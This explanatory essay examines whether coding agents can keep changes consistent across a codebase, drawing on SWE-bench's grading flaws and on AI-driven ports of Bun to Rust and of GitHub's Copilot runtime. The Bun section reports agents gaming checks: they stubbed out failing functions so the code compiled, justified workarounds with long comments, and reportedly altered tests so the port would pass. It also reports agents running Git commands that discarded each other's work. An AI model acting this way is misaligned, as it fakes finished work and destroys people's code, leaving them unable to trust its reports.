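# Can AI Automate Software Work That Must Stay Consistent Across a Whole Codebase?

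## What it means for a codebase to be consistent, and how coding agents work on one

A codebase is the source code of a piece of software together with its tests, settings and documentation. Its parts depend on one another, so changing one often requires changing others to match. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit code and run commands in a codebase, and decides its own next step. Companies now sell these agents as a way to hand over programming work, but the usual tests of them use small repairs that affect little other code. Much real software work needs global consistency, which means that a change must agree with all the relevant code, behaviour, shared rules and design, including the parts it does not edit.

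### A change of unit

Suppose a program that converts video files for customers has a function, `job_duration`, that returns how long a conversion ran in whole seconds. Many conversions now finish in under a second, so a developer changes the function to return milliseconds. The edit is one line long, but the function now returns 12,000 where it used to return 12, and everything that uses the number has to change too.

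| What uses the number | What goes wrong if nobody updates it | What catches the error |
|---|---|---|
| A status page that prints "took 12 s" | It prints "took 12000 s" | A test, if one compares the page with the expected text |
| An alert for jobs over 300, meaning five minutes | It fires for any job longer than 0.3 seconds | Perhaps no test: one that feeds the alert an invented 301 still passes |
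| A database holding two years of durations | Averages mix the units: a 12-second job from before the change and one from after it average 6,006 | Nothing |
| The documentation | It still promises seconds | Nothing, until a reader trips over it |
| A billing service with its own codebase, which fetches the number over the network and charges by the second | Invoices come out a thousand times too high | Nothing here; the service's own tests may run on a saved copy of an old reply |

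A compiler, the program that translates source code into something a machine can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules, catches none of this because the function still returns a whole number. The developer could get some help from the compiler by renaming the function `job_duration_ms`, or by having it return a special `Milliseconds` type. Every caller that still relied on the old name or type would then fail to compile, and the error messages would show the developer where to make fixes. They would not cover the old database rows or the billing service, which are outside the codebase.

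### Four kinds of consistency

The table mixes several sorts of agreement, and it helps to separate them, because different things guard each one.

The simplest kind of consistency is matching names and types. Every call must refer to a function that exists, pass it the right arguments and use the result according to its type. In many languages a compiler checks this across the whole codebase, but the change of unit passes that check.

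Preserved behaviour means that what worked before a change still works after it. When something stops working, programmers call it a regression. They usually guard against regressions with tests. A test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one, so it covers only what somebody thought to write down. In *A model of large program development*, a study of IBM's operating system OS/360, Belady and Lehman (1976) pointed out that tests can reveal deviations from expected behaviour but cannot show that no faults remain. How much tests reveal also depends on how well their designers understand the whole program.

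Shared rules are conventions that many parts of a program must follow, even if no part states them. Memory is the standard example. A program written in C asks the system for a block of memory and must later give it back, or "free" it. If one function obtains a block and passes it to another, the codebase needs a rule about which function frees it. If both do, the program may crash or corrupt its data, and if neither does, it slowly uses up the machine's memory. Each function looks fine when read alone. "All durations are in seconds" is a similar rule, and the developer above broke it with one edit.

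The remaining kind is a design that keeps later changes easy. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for a small program that makes every rotation of each line of text (the first word moves to the end, and so on) and lists all the rotations alphabetically. One design gives each processing step its own module, and nearly every module reads the lines directly from memory, where characters are packed four to a machine word. The other design puts a single module in charge of the lines, and the rest of the program gets characters by calling that module's functions. Changing the packing means editing every module in the first design but only one in the second. Parnas called his criterion information hiding, meaning that each module hides some design decision from all the others. He also noted that the two designs could conceivably produce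 identical machine code. If they did, no test of the running program could distinguish them, yet the first would take far more work to change. If the video program had kept its unit of time inside one module, the switch to milliseconds could have been confined to that module.

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, described how a compiler's good design was lost. One group of programmers wanted to extend another group's compiler to a slightly larger language. They had the full program text, extensive documentation and access to the original group. In several major cases, they ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length and proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. The original group spotted these cases instantly. About ten years later, after other programmers had taken over without the original group's advice, the original structure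 was still visible, but the additions had made it useless. Naur concluded that programmers hold a "theory" of their program, an understanding of how it maps onto the world and why each part is as it is, which documents cannot convey. There may be many correct ways to make a given change, but only some of them fit the theory. He called rebuilding the theory from documents alone "strictly impossible". A couple of cases that he had experienced or heard about first-hand are weak evidence for such a strong claim. But if he is even partly right, this is a problem for coding agents, since an agent that opens an unfamiliar codebase has little besides text to go on.

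Lehman spent decades studying what happens to programs as changes accumulate. From data on OS/360, he and Belady drew the "law" that a system's structure decays as people change it, unless they do specific work to prevent that. They measured complexity by the share of the system's modules that each release touched, which they admitted was crude. *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, 1980) reports that some 70% of American spending on programs in 1977 went on maintenance, meaning every change after the first version. Neamtiu, Xie and Chen later tested Lehman's eight laws on 705 releases of nine open-source projects. Only continuing change and continuing growth held for every project; the law of decay did not. So decay is common but avoidable. Programmers use the term technical debt for the extra work that an old shortcut or bad design adds to later changes.

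### What an agent does with a request

Developers keep a codebase in a folder called a repository and record its history with a version-control program such as Git. Each recorded step is a commit. A patch is a set of lines to add and remove that turns one version of the code into another. A developer who wants a project to adopt a patch opens a pull request, a page where the project's maintainers can read the patch, ask for changes, and merge it into the main version or turn it down. Most established projects also have a test suite, a collection of tests that a computer can run together.

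A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, its context window. A large codebase exceeds that limit many times over, so the agent works from whichever files it has opened. The program around the model, the harness, supplies its tools, instructions and working loop. OpenAI's Codex CLI, an agent that runs on the developer's own machine, is a representative case. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described its loop for OpenAI, and *The Secret Sauce of the Codex Agent Loop*, a third-party digest of his post, boils it down to a cycle that runs roughly like this:

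1. The harness sends the model the user's request, with standing instructions and a list of tools, for example to search files, edit them or run a command.
2. The model answers with a tool call or with plain text.
3. If the answer is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.
4. If the conversation has filled the context window, the harness swaps the history for a compressed version and carries on.
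5. If the answer is plain text, the loop ends, and the text goes to the user as the agent's report.

An agent asked to make `job_duration` return milliseconds would probably search for the function's name, open the files that turn up, edit the function and its callers, run the test suite, fix whatever fails and report success. The search would find the status page and the alert, as well as the documentation if it uses the function's name. The old rows and the billing service are not in the repository, so an agent, like a person, would have to think of them unprompted.

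The loop ends when the model stops calling tools. The only checks on the work inside the loop are the tests and other commands the agent chooses to run. A more reliable judgment requires an outside check, a source of truth about correctness that the agent did not write, such as an older version of the program, someone else's test suite, a compiler or a person.

### How benchmarks grade a patch

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench, which researchers released in 2023, takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source projects in the programming language Python. Each task begins with an issue, a bug report or request on the code-hosting site GitHub, that the project's developers have already resolved with a pull request. The benchmark goes back to the base commit, the version just before the repair, and gives the agent that code and the text of the issue.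 The agent returns a patch. The benchmark then runs hidden tests, which the agent cannot see, and OpenAI, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), described the two sets:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass once the patch is in. They check that the agent did what the issue asked for.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass on the old code and must go on passing. They check for regressions.

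The agent gets credit only if every test in both sets passes. These tasks are isolated, meaning each starts from human-written code and gets a single grade.

Of the four kinds of consistency, this method measures preserved behaviour most directly, to the extent that the project's developers wrote tests for it. It catches mismatched names and types only when a test runs the line containing them, because Python does not check them beforehand. A broken shared rule counts only if it makes a test fail, and design does not count at all. For this reason, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) warn in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* that a "resolved" task does not establish that the project's maintainers would accept the patch. The research organisation METR found in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that maintainers would not have merged many patches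 that had passed the tests. The maintainers reviewed patches for 95 tasks from five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one, and METR scaled the results by how the original human patches fared in the same kind of review.

### SWE-bench Verified

For about a year and a half, the most prominent benchmark score for coding agents came from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI released in August 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewers per task, and removed the unfair ones, leaving 500.

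The repairs in it are small. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, give 14 lines per task, METR counted about 17 in its own sample, and Raykar (2025) found a mean of 11 and a median of 4. One repair to the web framework Django adds two lines that make a login function return immediately if the username or password is missing. Another changes the ending of two text patterns so that a username can no longer end in a line break. Shayanfar and colleagues found that most patches in the set touch a single file. Across the five benchmarks they studied, agents tended to succeed when the change was less spread out and the code around it was less central to the program.

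Patch length indicates how much consistency work a task required, because the reference repair includes every follow-on edit the original developers made. If the whole repair was 14 lines in one file, very little else had to change. A short patch can still break distant code, and the pass-to-pass tests may catch that, so a high score is a little evidence that an agent avoids regressions. It is almost no evidence that the agent would find every place that depends on a changed unit of time.

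OpenAI stopped reporting the score on 23 February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same, for reasons unrelated to consistency. Top scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to understand the remaining failures. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs but the description covers only one. The flawed tasks number about 82, a sixth of the whole benchmark. A score of 80.9% leaves about 95 tasks unsolved, so flawed tasks could account for much of the gap.

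The other problem was memorization. Public repositories end up in training data, and each of the three models OpenAI probed (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Gemini did so for a Django task given only the task's identifier. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. The research institute Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. Better tests and unseen problems would fix these faults, but the typical repair would still be four lines long.

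Newer benchmarks use larger tasks. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* describes a set of refactoring tasks, in which the agent reorganises code without changing what it does. Some of them change how one module exposes its functions to the rest, and the agent has to update every caller, keep the old behaviour, delete stale code and correct the documentation, much as in the milliseconds example. The best scores on the set are just under 50%. Agents also do worse on long sequences of requests. Cuadron and Gupta's agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of chains of twenty successive requests on the same code.

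## Translating Bun from Zig to Rust in eleven days

In May 2026, an engineer used coding agents to make a change far larger than any in those benchmarks. The agents rewrote Bun in Rust while trying to keep its behaviour the same. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and it also installs packages, bundles code for websites and runs tests. Users download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. The agents started from 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files and finished in eleven days.

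*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the fullest account of the port, and Sumner is not a neutral source. Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, employs him and makes the model that did the work, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also runs on Bun. But the code and its history are public, so outsiders have been able to check parts of his account.

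### Who frees the memory

Sumner wanted to leave Zig because of a class of memory bugs that his team kept fixing one at a time. These included leaks (memory that is never freed), double frees, and use-after-free errors, in which the program keeps using memory it has already freed.

Bun is unusually prone to memory bugs because data constantly passes between JavaScript, which has a garbage collector that automatically frees values the program no longer needs, and Bun's Zig code, which freed its own memory by hand. In one bug, the function that sends data over the network by UDP noted where a block of data was, ran some of the user's JavaScript, and then sent the data. If the user's code had given the block away, the function read memory that no longer belonged to it.

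A value's lifetime is the period when its memory is valid, and every function that uses the value has to be consistent about when that period ends. In Zig, programmers write a `defer` statement wherever cleanup is needed, and have to make sure themselves that they haven't missed any. In Rust, each value has an owner, and the compiler inserts the cleanup where the owner goes out of scope. The compiler's borrow checker also rejects code that could use the value afterwards. In the Rust version, the compiler would enforce a rule that Bun's developers used to have to remember.

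The translation is difficult because Rust code needs explicit decisions about lifetimes that the Zig code doesn't contain. Two agents translating different files might make conflicting decisions about which file's code frees a network connection's memory. At best, the two files won't compile together. At worst, the agents resort to raw pointers, which are memory addresses that the borrow checker doesn't track, and the program compiles but then crashes.

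### Writing the decisions down first

Before any agent translated a file, Sumner decided to convert the whole program at once, because replacing it piece by piece needs temporary code to join the old and new parts. He also decided to have the Rust follow the Zig almost line for line, so that his team would recognise it, and to leave turning it into more natural Rust for later.

He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in Bun's Zig should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers into a file called `PORTING.md`. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, Gergely quotes some of the file's roughly 600 lines. The guide banned Rust's `async` functions, because the Zig version used callbacks and the port had to do the same. It banned the standard library's modules for files, networking and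 processes, because Bun makes its own system calls. If the borrow checker rejected a direct translation, the agent was to copy the value it needed into a local variable and leave a `PORT NOTE` comment for anyone who later compared the two versions. It was not to use a raw pointer just to get rid of the error.

Lifetimes needed more than general rules, since they differ from one piece of data to the next. Sumner had agents go through every struct in the program (a struct is a group of named fields, such as everything Bun records about one connection) and trace how the code used each field. An agent proposed a lifetime for the field, two others tried to find fault with it, and the agreed answer went into a table called `LIFETIMES.tsv`. More agents then checked the guide and the table against each other for contradictions, and Sumner read both himself.

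The two files served as the agents' shared memory. Each agent started with an empty context window, but all of them could read the same decisions. Naur argued that documents cannot convey a programmer's understanding of a program, but a translator needs much less than that. The agents had to make the Rust close a connection at the same moment as the Zig, which they could consult, but they didn't have to know why Bun closes it then.

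The first trial covered three files. Sumner says one agent translated each file, two checked it against the Zig original and the written rules, and another applied the corrections. In a guide for companies planning similar projects, Anthropic (2026) describes a further comparison in which one agent translated the three files by the rules, another translated them "like a senior Rust engineer", and a third turned the differences into new rules. According to the guide, Sumner caught two critical problems this way that would otherwise have spread through all 1,448 files. Anthropic recommends discarding a trial's translations because the trial is meant to improve the rules.

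### One implementer, two reviewers

In nearly every later stage, one agent did a piece of work, at least two others reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers had separate context windows, which held the diff (the lines added and removed) but none of the first agent's reasoning. They were told to assume the code was wrong and find out how. When the job was translation, they also had to compare the Rust with the Zig. Sumner kept the reviewers separate because, he says, an agent is biased towards getting its own code accepted, as a human author is.

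One bug that a reviewer caught concerned pipes, the channels through which Bun reads the output of other programs it has started. On Windows, Bun relies on a C library called libuv to close them. The translated code compiled and looked plausible, but it would have run like this:

1. The Rust code holds the pipe in a `Box`, an owner that frees its contents when it goes out of use.
2. The code asks libuv to close the pipe and supplies a callback, a function for libuv to run once the pipe has closed. The callback frees the pipe's memory.
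3. libuv doesn't finish at once. It keeps the pipe's address and completes the job on the next turn of Bun's event loop.
4. Meanwhile, the Rust code reaches the end of that branch. The `Box` goes out of use, and Rust frees the memory.
5. libuv comes back to the address and uses memory that is no longer valid. Then the callback frees it a second time.

The compiler missed this because its checks don't cover C code, and nothing in the Rust types recorded that libuv still held the address. The same lines would have been correct in Zig, which doesn't free memory automatically. In the faithful Rust translation, the automatic cleanup that made Rust attractive added an extra free. The fix was to call `Box::leak` on the pipe first, which turns off automatic cleanup for that value and leaves the freeing to the callback.

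Sumner shows three such catches and says there were many more. He does not say how often the reviewers objected to correct code or how many bugs they missed, but at least nineteen errors got through. The reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code, so a misconception that affects all of the model's work could get past them.

### Sixty-four agents in one repository

The full translation went wrong about two minutes after it began. The agents were all working in the same folder, so Git commands that are safe for a developer working alone could affect other agents' work. One agent ran `git stash`, which sets aside all uncommitted changes. Another ran `git stash pop`, which brings changes back, and then an agent ran `git reset HEAD --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes.

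Giving each agent its own working copy of the repository, which Git calls a worktree, would have filled the disk. Sumner instead had Claude change the standing instructions to forbid every Git command, including stash and reset, except one that commits a specific file. Agents could not run Rust's compiler either, because each run takes minutes. Sumner then divided the work among four worktrees with sixteen agents in each.

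At its peak, this arrangement produced about 1,300 lines of code a minute. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, kiriz's analysis of the port's commit history, found a median gap of nine seconds between commits, far too short to compile anything. According to Anthropic's guide, when reviewers kept finding the same mistake in different files, the team added a sentence to the rules and regenerated the affected files instead of correcting each one by hand. This kept the files consistent with each other and with the Zig code, whereas correcting one file by hand would have left the others following the old rule.

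The translation took about two days, by Gergely's count. Every line had been through two reviewers by then, but Sumner said "absolutely none of it worked yet".

### From 16,000 compiler errors to a passing test suite

The next stage was to make the program compile. Sumner wanted to split it into about 100 crates, the units that Rust compiles separately. Rust doesn't allow circular dependencies between crates, but Bun's Zig code had always compiled as one unit and was full of them. Agents worked out where the code causing them should go and moved it, which exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. A script ran the compiler on a crate and saved the errors in a file, and the agents divided them up and fixed them without running the compiler themselves. Judging by the commit history, they began with the crates that depend on no others, then moved on to the crates that depend on those.

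When told to get the crates to compile, some agents replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which compile but do none of the work. A compiler can't catch this, because a stub with the right name and types passes all its checks. Some agents also wrote suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner gave the reviewers a new rule that code needing a paragraph to justify it is wrong and must be fixed, and the problem stopped within hours.

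The compiled program had linker errors, and after the agents fixed those, it crashed on startup. Agents then went through Bun's subcommands (`bun test`, `bun build` and so on), using the crash reports as their next list of bugs to fix, until Bun could run a test file.

Then they turned to the test suite. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the team could require the Rust version to pass the same tests as the Zig version. On Debian Linux, the suite makes nearly 1.4 million individual checks in 60,624 tests. The agents took about 100 test files at a time and fixed whatever failed. Some tests use up every available network connection or start around 10,000 processes, so Sumner had the operating system cap each run's memory and processor time. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. To stop dozens of agents from rebuilding Bun at once,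 a single process collected their patches, rebuilt the program, reran the affected tests and passed on the results.

The team also ran the suite on its continuous integration servers, which build and test each version on every operating system Bun supports. Over two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. The whole suite passed on Linux a day and a half later, and Windows took longest. On 14 May, the suite passed on all six platforms, and Sumner merged the port.

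He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and that he checked that the tests were running. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* (2026) relays a complaint that somebody had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Some alterations would be legitimate. One test checked that Bun failed with an error on a settings file containing 25,000 nested tables. The Rust version used less memory per level and read the file successfully, so the test failed although nothing was wrong. It isn't clear how many of the changes were like that.

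### The cost, and the nineteen regressions

Up to the merge, the agents had produced 690 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and read about 78 billion, most of them repeats that Anthropic bills at a lower rate. That would cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, though Gergely points out that the company's real cost was lower. The $165,000 excludes everything after the merge, including eleven rounds of AI security review and the three months of work before the public release. Sumner guesses that the same job would have taken three engineers who knew the code a year.

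It also leaves out Sumner's own time. He spent most of the eleven days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions. kiriz counted only 88 commits from Sumner's machine, out of 6,755, but commits don't record time spent prompting or reading.

By 8 July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages and behaves differently. Sumner explains four:

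| What the Zig code did | What the Rust code did | What users saw |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the call inside `assert(...)` in every build | Dropped the call inside `debug_assert!(...)` from release builds | Live reloading broke in some React projects |
| Ignored a stray last byte when reading certain text | Stopped the program on the stray byte | Bun crashed on that text |
| Stored long file names in blocks of 2,048 | Used blocks of 64, a placeholder that nobody replaced | Bun crashed on projects with very many files |
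| Handled colour markers before inserting package names | Handled them afterwards | The package `oxfmt` appeared as `oxfmtr` |

In the `assert` case, the call inside the brackets added a file to the list that Bun reloads when the code changes. Developers' debug builds kept the call, so everything worked for them, but the release builds that users got left it out. The lines matched in the two versions, so a reviewer could spot the bug only by knowing that Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, while Rust's `debug_assert!` is removed from release builds along with everything inside it. The placeholder had a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real value, but that phase never did.

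The port also removed 128 bugs that occurred in the last Zig version, by Sumner's count. The old version leaked about 3 MB each time a program called `Bun.build()`, so after 2,000 builds in a row it was using 6,745 MB, compared with 609 MB for the new version. The team had tried to fix this leak in Zig but was not sure enough of the fix to merge it.

Anthropic started shipping the port inside Claude Code on 17 June, two months before Bun's own users got a stable release. Sumner wrote that startup on Linux became 10% faster and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, searched his copy of Claude Code in July and found the version number 1.4.0, which Bun had not yet released, and the names of 563 Rust source files. So the port was in use on users' machines by then, but the only evidence of how smoothly it ran comes from Anthropic.

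### The public release and later bugs

Sumner had announced that Bun 1.4, the first stable version in Rust, would come out on 7 July. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a developer who uses Bun, listed the promised dates as they passed without a release. Bun 1.4 came out on 20 August, fourteen weeks after the merge.

The team's announcement, *Bun 1.4* (2026) by jarred, ciro and colleagues, lists over 2,900 fixed issues since version 1.3 and 1,517 additional passing tests from the suite of Node.js, the older runtime that Bun imitates. Claude Code's median processor use fell from 5.8% to 2.5%. The team attributes this to changes in how Bun schedules garbage collection and allocates memory, so the drop is little evidence for or against the translation. In July, Sumner had credited the rewrite with cutting 5.5 MB from the macOS version, but by August that version was about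 1 MB larger than the last one in Zig.

Bugs since then have come from several sources. jarred's *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) describes a release on 4 September with 202 fixes. That release also introduced two regressions. One made `bun build` give two variables the same name, so programs using the web framework Elysia would not load. Bun's notes for version 1.4.2, which fixed both regressions, also describe a crash in `bun install` and a bug that could make Bun close the same file twice and accidentally close an unrelated one. The notes don't give the origin of these two bugs. Closing a file twice is similar to freeing memory twice, and Rust prevents a double close only if the code gives the open file an owner.

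By 30 October, the hosting company Trigger.dev was running its customers' tasks on Bun 1.4.4. Allam (2026) writes in *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* that this version includes fixes from Bun's October security advisories. The two he names concern a data-compression component and a list of trusted certificates, and neither appears to be a translation error.

### Whether the tests were enough

The sharpest criticism came from Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig. He has a stake too, since Bun was the best-known program written in Zig and relations between the two projects had soured. He admits that he hadn't thought the technology could do the port and that Sumner succeeded. But in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust the test suite to check a million lines of Rust that no human had reviewed, when it had missed so many bugs in the Zig version.

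AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) replies that the guide, the trial, the reviewers and the staged checks amount to serious engineering. That answers the charge of carelessness but not Kelley's question about the tests.

The port relied on different checks for different errors. Most of the old bugs appeared only with rare timing, such as when a callback gave away a block of data at the wrong moment, and tests seldom reproduce that. The test suite checked that ordinary behaviour had survived, while the compiler guarded against memory errors. Kelley's objection is strongest for errors that neither check catches, such as the pipe bug, which only a reviewer found.

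The Bun team has since used more than a test suite to check a port. Sumner (2026) announced `bun check`, a port of Microsoft's TypeScript type checker, in *Bun v1.4.3*. It passes all 51,210 of the original's conformance checks. The team also deliberately broke the configuration of 72 open-source projects and compared the two checkers' error messages by file, line, column and code. This tested the port on inputs for which nobody had written down the right answer. Mike Krieger of Anthropic did something similar when he ported a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript. He had no test suite that would run on both versions, so he ran seven realistic scenarios through each and treated any difference in output as a bug. More comparisons like these might have caught some of Bun's nineteen regressions, since the Zig version was still available.

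### Unsafe code

Rust lets programmers mark a block of code as `unsafe`, which permits operations that the compiler cannot check. In July, Bun had about 13,000 uses of the keyword, covering about 27,000 of its 780,000 lines of Rust. Piirainen argues that with so many uses, the rewrite failed to deliver the memory safety that was its purpose.

Sumner replies that 78% of the unsafe blocks are a single line, either a pointer that came from C++ or a call into a C library. Bun depends on several such libraries, including its JavaScript engine, so some unsafe code will always remain. The Zig version had no keyword to mark risky lines, so a developer hunting for a memory bug now has far less code to search. But the share of lines that are unsafe understates the risk, because an unsafe line is correct only if the code around it follows certain rules, such as not freeing a pipe that libuv is still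 closing. The compiler cannot enforce these rules, so in each of those 13,000 places an agent or a person still has to know what the rest of the program does.

### Who understands the result

Sumner says that anyone who understood the Zig version can understand the Rust. This is plausible because the translation is nearly line for line, and he shows a function in both languages that differs little except in spelling. He didn't read all of the million lines the port added, but he compared a good deal of the Rust with the Zig and checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies. Liu (2026) points out in *My Thoughts on Bun's Rust Rewrite* that Bun's architecture and data structures were developed in Zig. The agents started from a design that people had already worked out, so the port is weak evidence of whether they could have produced one.

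Keeping that understanding is harder. Sumner plans to rework the code gradually into more natural Rust, which will make it look less like the program his team knew. Agents also write most of the changes now. Piirainen counted 15,800 commits in a month from robobun, the project's automated account, against 790 from Sumner, and more than 5,000 pull requests waiting for a decision. He quotes Sumner as writing that most of Bun's pull requests now "come from Claude prompting Claude". But OpenNET's *Утверждён перевод JavaScript-платформы Bun на язык Rust* (2026) reported at the time of the merge that Sumner was hiring engineers with over five years' experience in C, C++ and Rust to maintain the code. Naur's compiler took about ten years to lose its structure under new maintainers, so it is too early to tell whether the same will happen to Bun's Rust version, which is less than a year old.

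## Replacing GitHub's Copilot runtime one component at a time

GitHub also moved a large program, the Copilot runtime, to Rust in 2026, but it kept releasing new versions throughout the work. The runtime is the harness behind GitHub's AI coding tools, including its command-line agent and the Copilot features in VS Code and Visual Studio. The original was written in TypeScript and ran on Node.js. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that the replacement has more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about 14.5 weeks. Coding agents wrote most of it, for roughly $120,000 in tokens.

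Stephen Toub, who led the port, works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. He had already tried agents on .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, where Microsoft counted 535 merged pull requests out of 878. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), his post on GitHub's blog, presents the port as a rewrite that would have been impractical before agents. He estimates that a whole team would have needed a year or two without them. Like Sumner's guess for Bun, this is an expert's estimate that was not tested by doing the project that way.

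GitHub merged the rewrite into the main version in 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). It merged nearly two every working day, each adding over 6,000 lines on average. GitHub kept releasing the runtime during the rewrite, while it was part TypeScript and part Rust. The two parts communicated through N-API, an interface that lets JavaScript programs call compiled code like an ordinary JavaScript function.

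### How to replace one component

Programmers have long replaced old systems this way, and an invented example shows how it works. Commands often print far more text than fits in a model's context window, so a harness has to shorten it. Suppose the TypeScript runtime has a function, `shorten`, that keeps the first 10,000 characters, and 14 other files call it. A pull request that moves it to Rust could go like this:

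1. A person or an agent picks the component. `shorten` is a good choice because it takes some text, returns some text and remembers nothing in between.
2. An agent writes the Rust version, with the TypeScript open as its specification.
3. The agent replaces the body of the TypeScript function with a line or two that pass the text to Rust and return the answer. This is the compatibility layer. The function keeps its name and its arguments, so none of the 14 callers has to change.
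4. The existing tests run. They still call the TypeScript function, so they now test the Rust code without anyone rewriting them.
5. Agents and people review the change.
6. The same pull request deletes the old TypeScript code.

The last step, deleting the old file, matters because other developers are still working on the program. Suppose one of them fixes a bug in the old `shorten` while an agent is porting it. If the old file stays in place, Git merges both changes without a conflict, and the fix ends up in code that nothing uses. If the port deletes the file, Git reports a conflict between the edit and the deletion, and someone has to carry the fix over. Deleting the old file also means there are never two copies to keep consistent.

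Components that hold state are harder to replace. Twenty parts of the runtime might use a session's list of messages, with five of them already in Rust. If each language keeps its own copy, an update to one copy leaves the other out of date. The usual rule is that one side owns the data and the other requests it from the owner. When ownership moves to Rust, every TypeScript part that read the list directly has to request it instead. A compiler checks this kind of shared rule only within one language, and the boundary between the languages moves with every pull request.

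### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

The second step is the most likely to go wrong because the old code is an incomplete specification. Some of its behavior comes from the language it's written in and isn't spelled out in the code.

JavaScript counts most characters as one unit of length, while Rust counts bytes, and a Japanese character takes three. A literal translation of `shorten` would therefore cut after 10,000 bytes. The two versions agree exactly on English output, so a test suite with only English examples would pass. On a log in Japanese, the cut falls in the middle of the 3,334th character, and Rust stops the program.

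Many such differences exist between the two languages. These are some that a port of a harness could run into:

| What the program does | TypeScript | A literal Rust translation | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the ID 9007199254740993 from a file | Rounds it to 9007199254740992 | Keeps it exact | The new version cannot find records that the old one saved under the rounded ID |
| Sorts 10, 9 and 1 with the default sort | 1, 10, 9, because it compares them as text | 1, 9, 10 | A saved position in the list now points to a different item |
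| Lists the available tools from a table in memory | In the order the program added them | In an order that can change from run to run | The start of each request to the model changes, so the provider's discount for repeated text no longer applies |
| Handles two results that arrive together | Works on one until it pauses, then the other | May work on both at once | One update occasionally overwrites the other |

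The last row is the hardest to test. JavaScript normally runs a program's code on a single thread, so a function that doesn't pause can read a value, change it and store it without other code running in between. TypeScript programmers rely on this constantly but rarely write it down. Rust programs often run on several threads. Rust's compiler prevents two threads from writing to the same memory at the same instant, but it accepts a program in which one thread reads a value, another thread changes it, and the first then stores a result based on the old value. Such a bug might appear once in ten thousand sessions.

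Most of Bun's regressions came from look-alike code too. But TypeScript differs more from Rust than Bun's original language does, and Rust's memory checks help less in a port from TypeScript because JavaScript's garbage collector already prevented most of the errors they catch.

Other hidden behaviour matters because people and systems outside the program have come to depend on it. According to Hyrum's law, once a program has enough users, someone will depend on each thing it observably does, even if the documentation doesn't promise it. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, compared the Copilot port with his own work on DasBlog, a blogging program that he began moving to a newer version of Microsoft's web platform in 2017. The old code was only about 40,000 lines of C#, but the new program also had to read existing settings, themes and news feeds, answer at old web addresses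 ending in `.aspx`, and accept users' existing passwords. A login test that creates a new user and signs in would pass even if every existing user were locked out.

A difference between the two versions can be an improvement. For example, keeping the exact ID in the table above is better than rounding it, if someone also converts the old records. An agent can find that two versions disagree, but someone has to know what the program is for to decide which is right.

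### Running both versions

The most direct way to find such behaviour is to run the old and new versions on the same input, as Krieger did. This is easy for a function like `shorten`, because a script can feed both versions a million pieces of text, including Japanese and broken text, and list every difference.

Comparing two versions of a whole agent runtime is harder, because the runtime acts on the world. If both versions handle the same live request, both may delete the same file or send the same message. The model can also give different answers to the same question, so two correct runtimes can soon be doing different things. A fair comparison therefore needs recordings. The team saves the model's replies and the tools' results from a real session, plays them back to both versions, and checks that each sends the same requests in the same order. The recordings cover only what happened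 in those sessions, but nobody has to invent test cases.

Deleting the old component in the same pull request makes this a little harder. The old code is still in Git's history, so a test can bring it back, but a user who hits a bug can switch to it only by going back to an earlier release. Some teams avoid this by keeping both versions behind a setting for a few weeks, but they then have to maintain two copies.

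### Copilot Cowork

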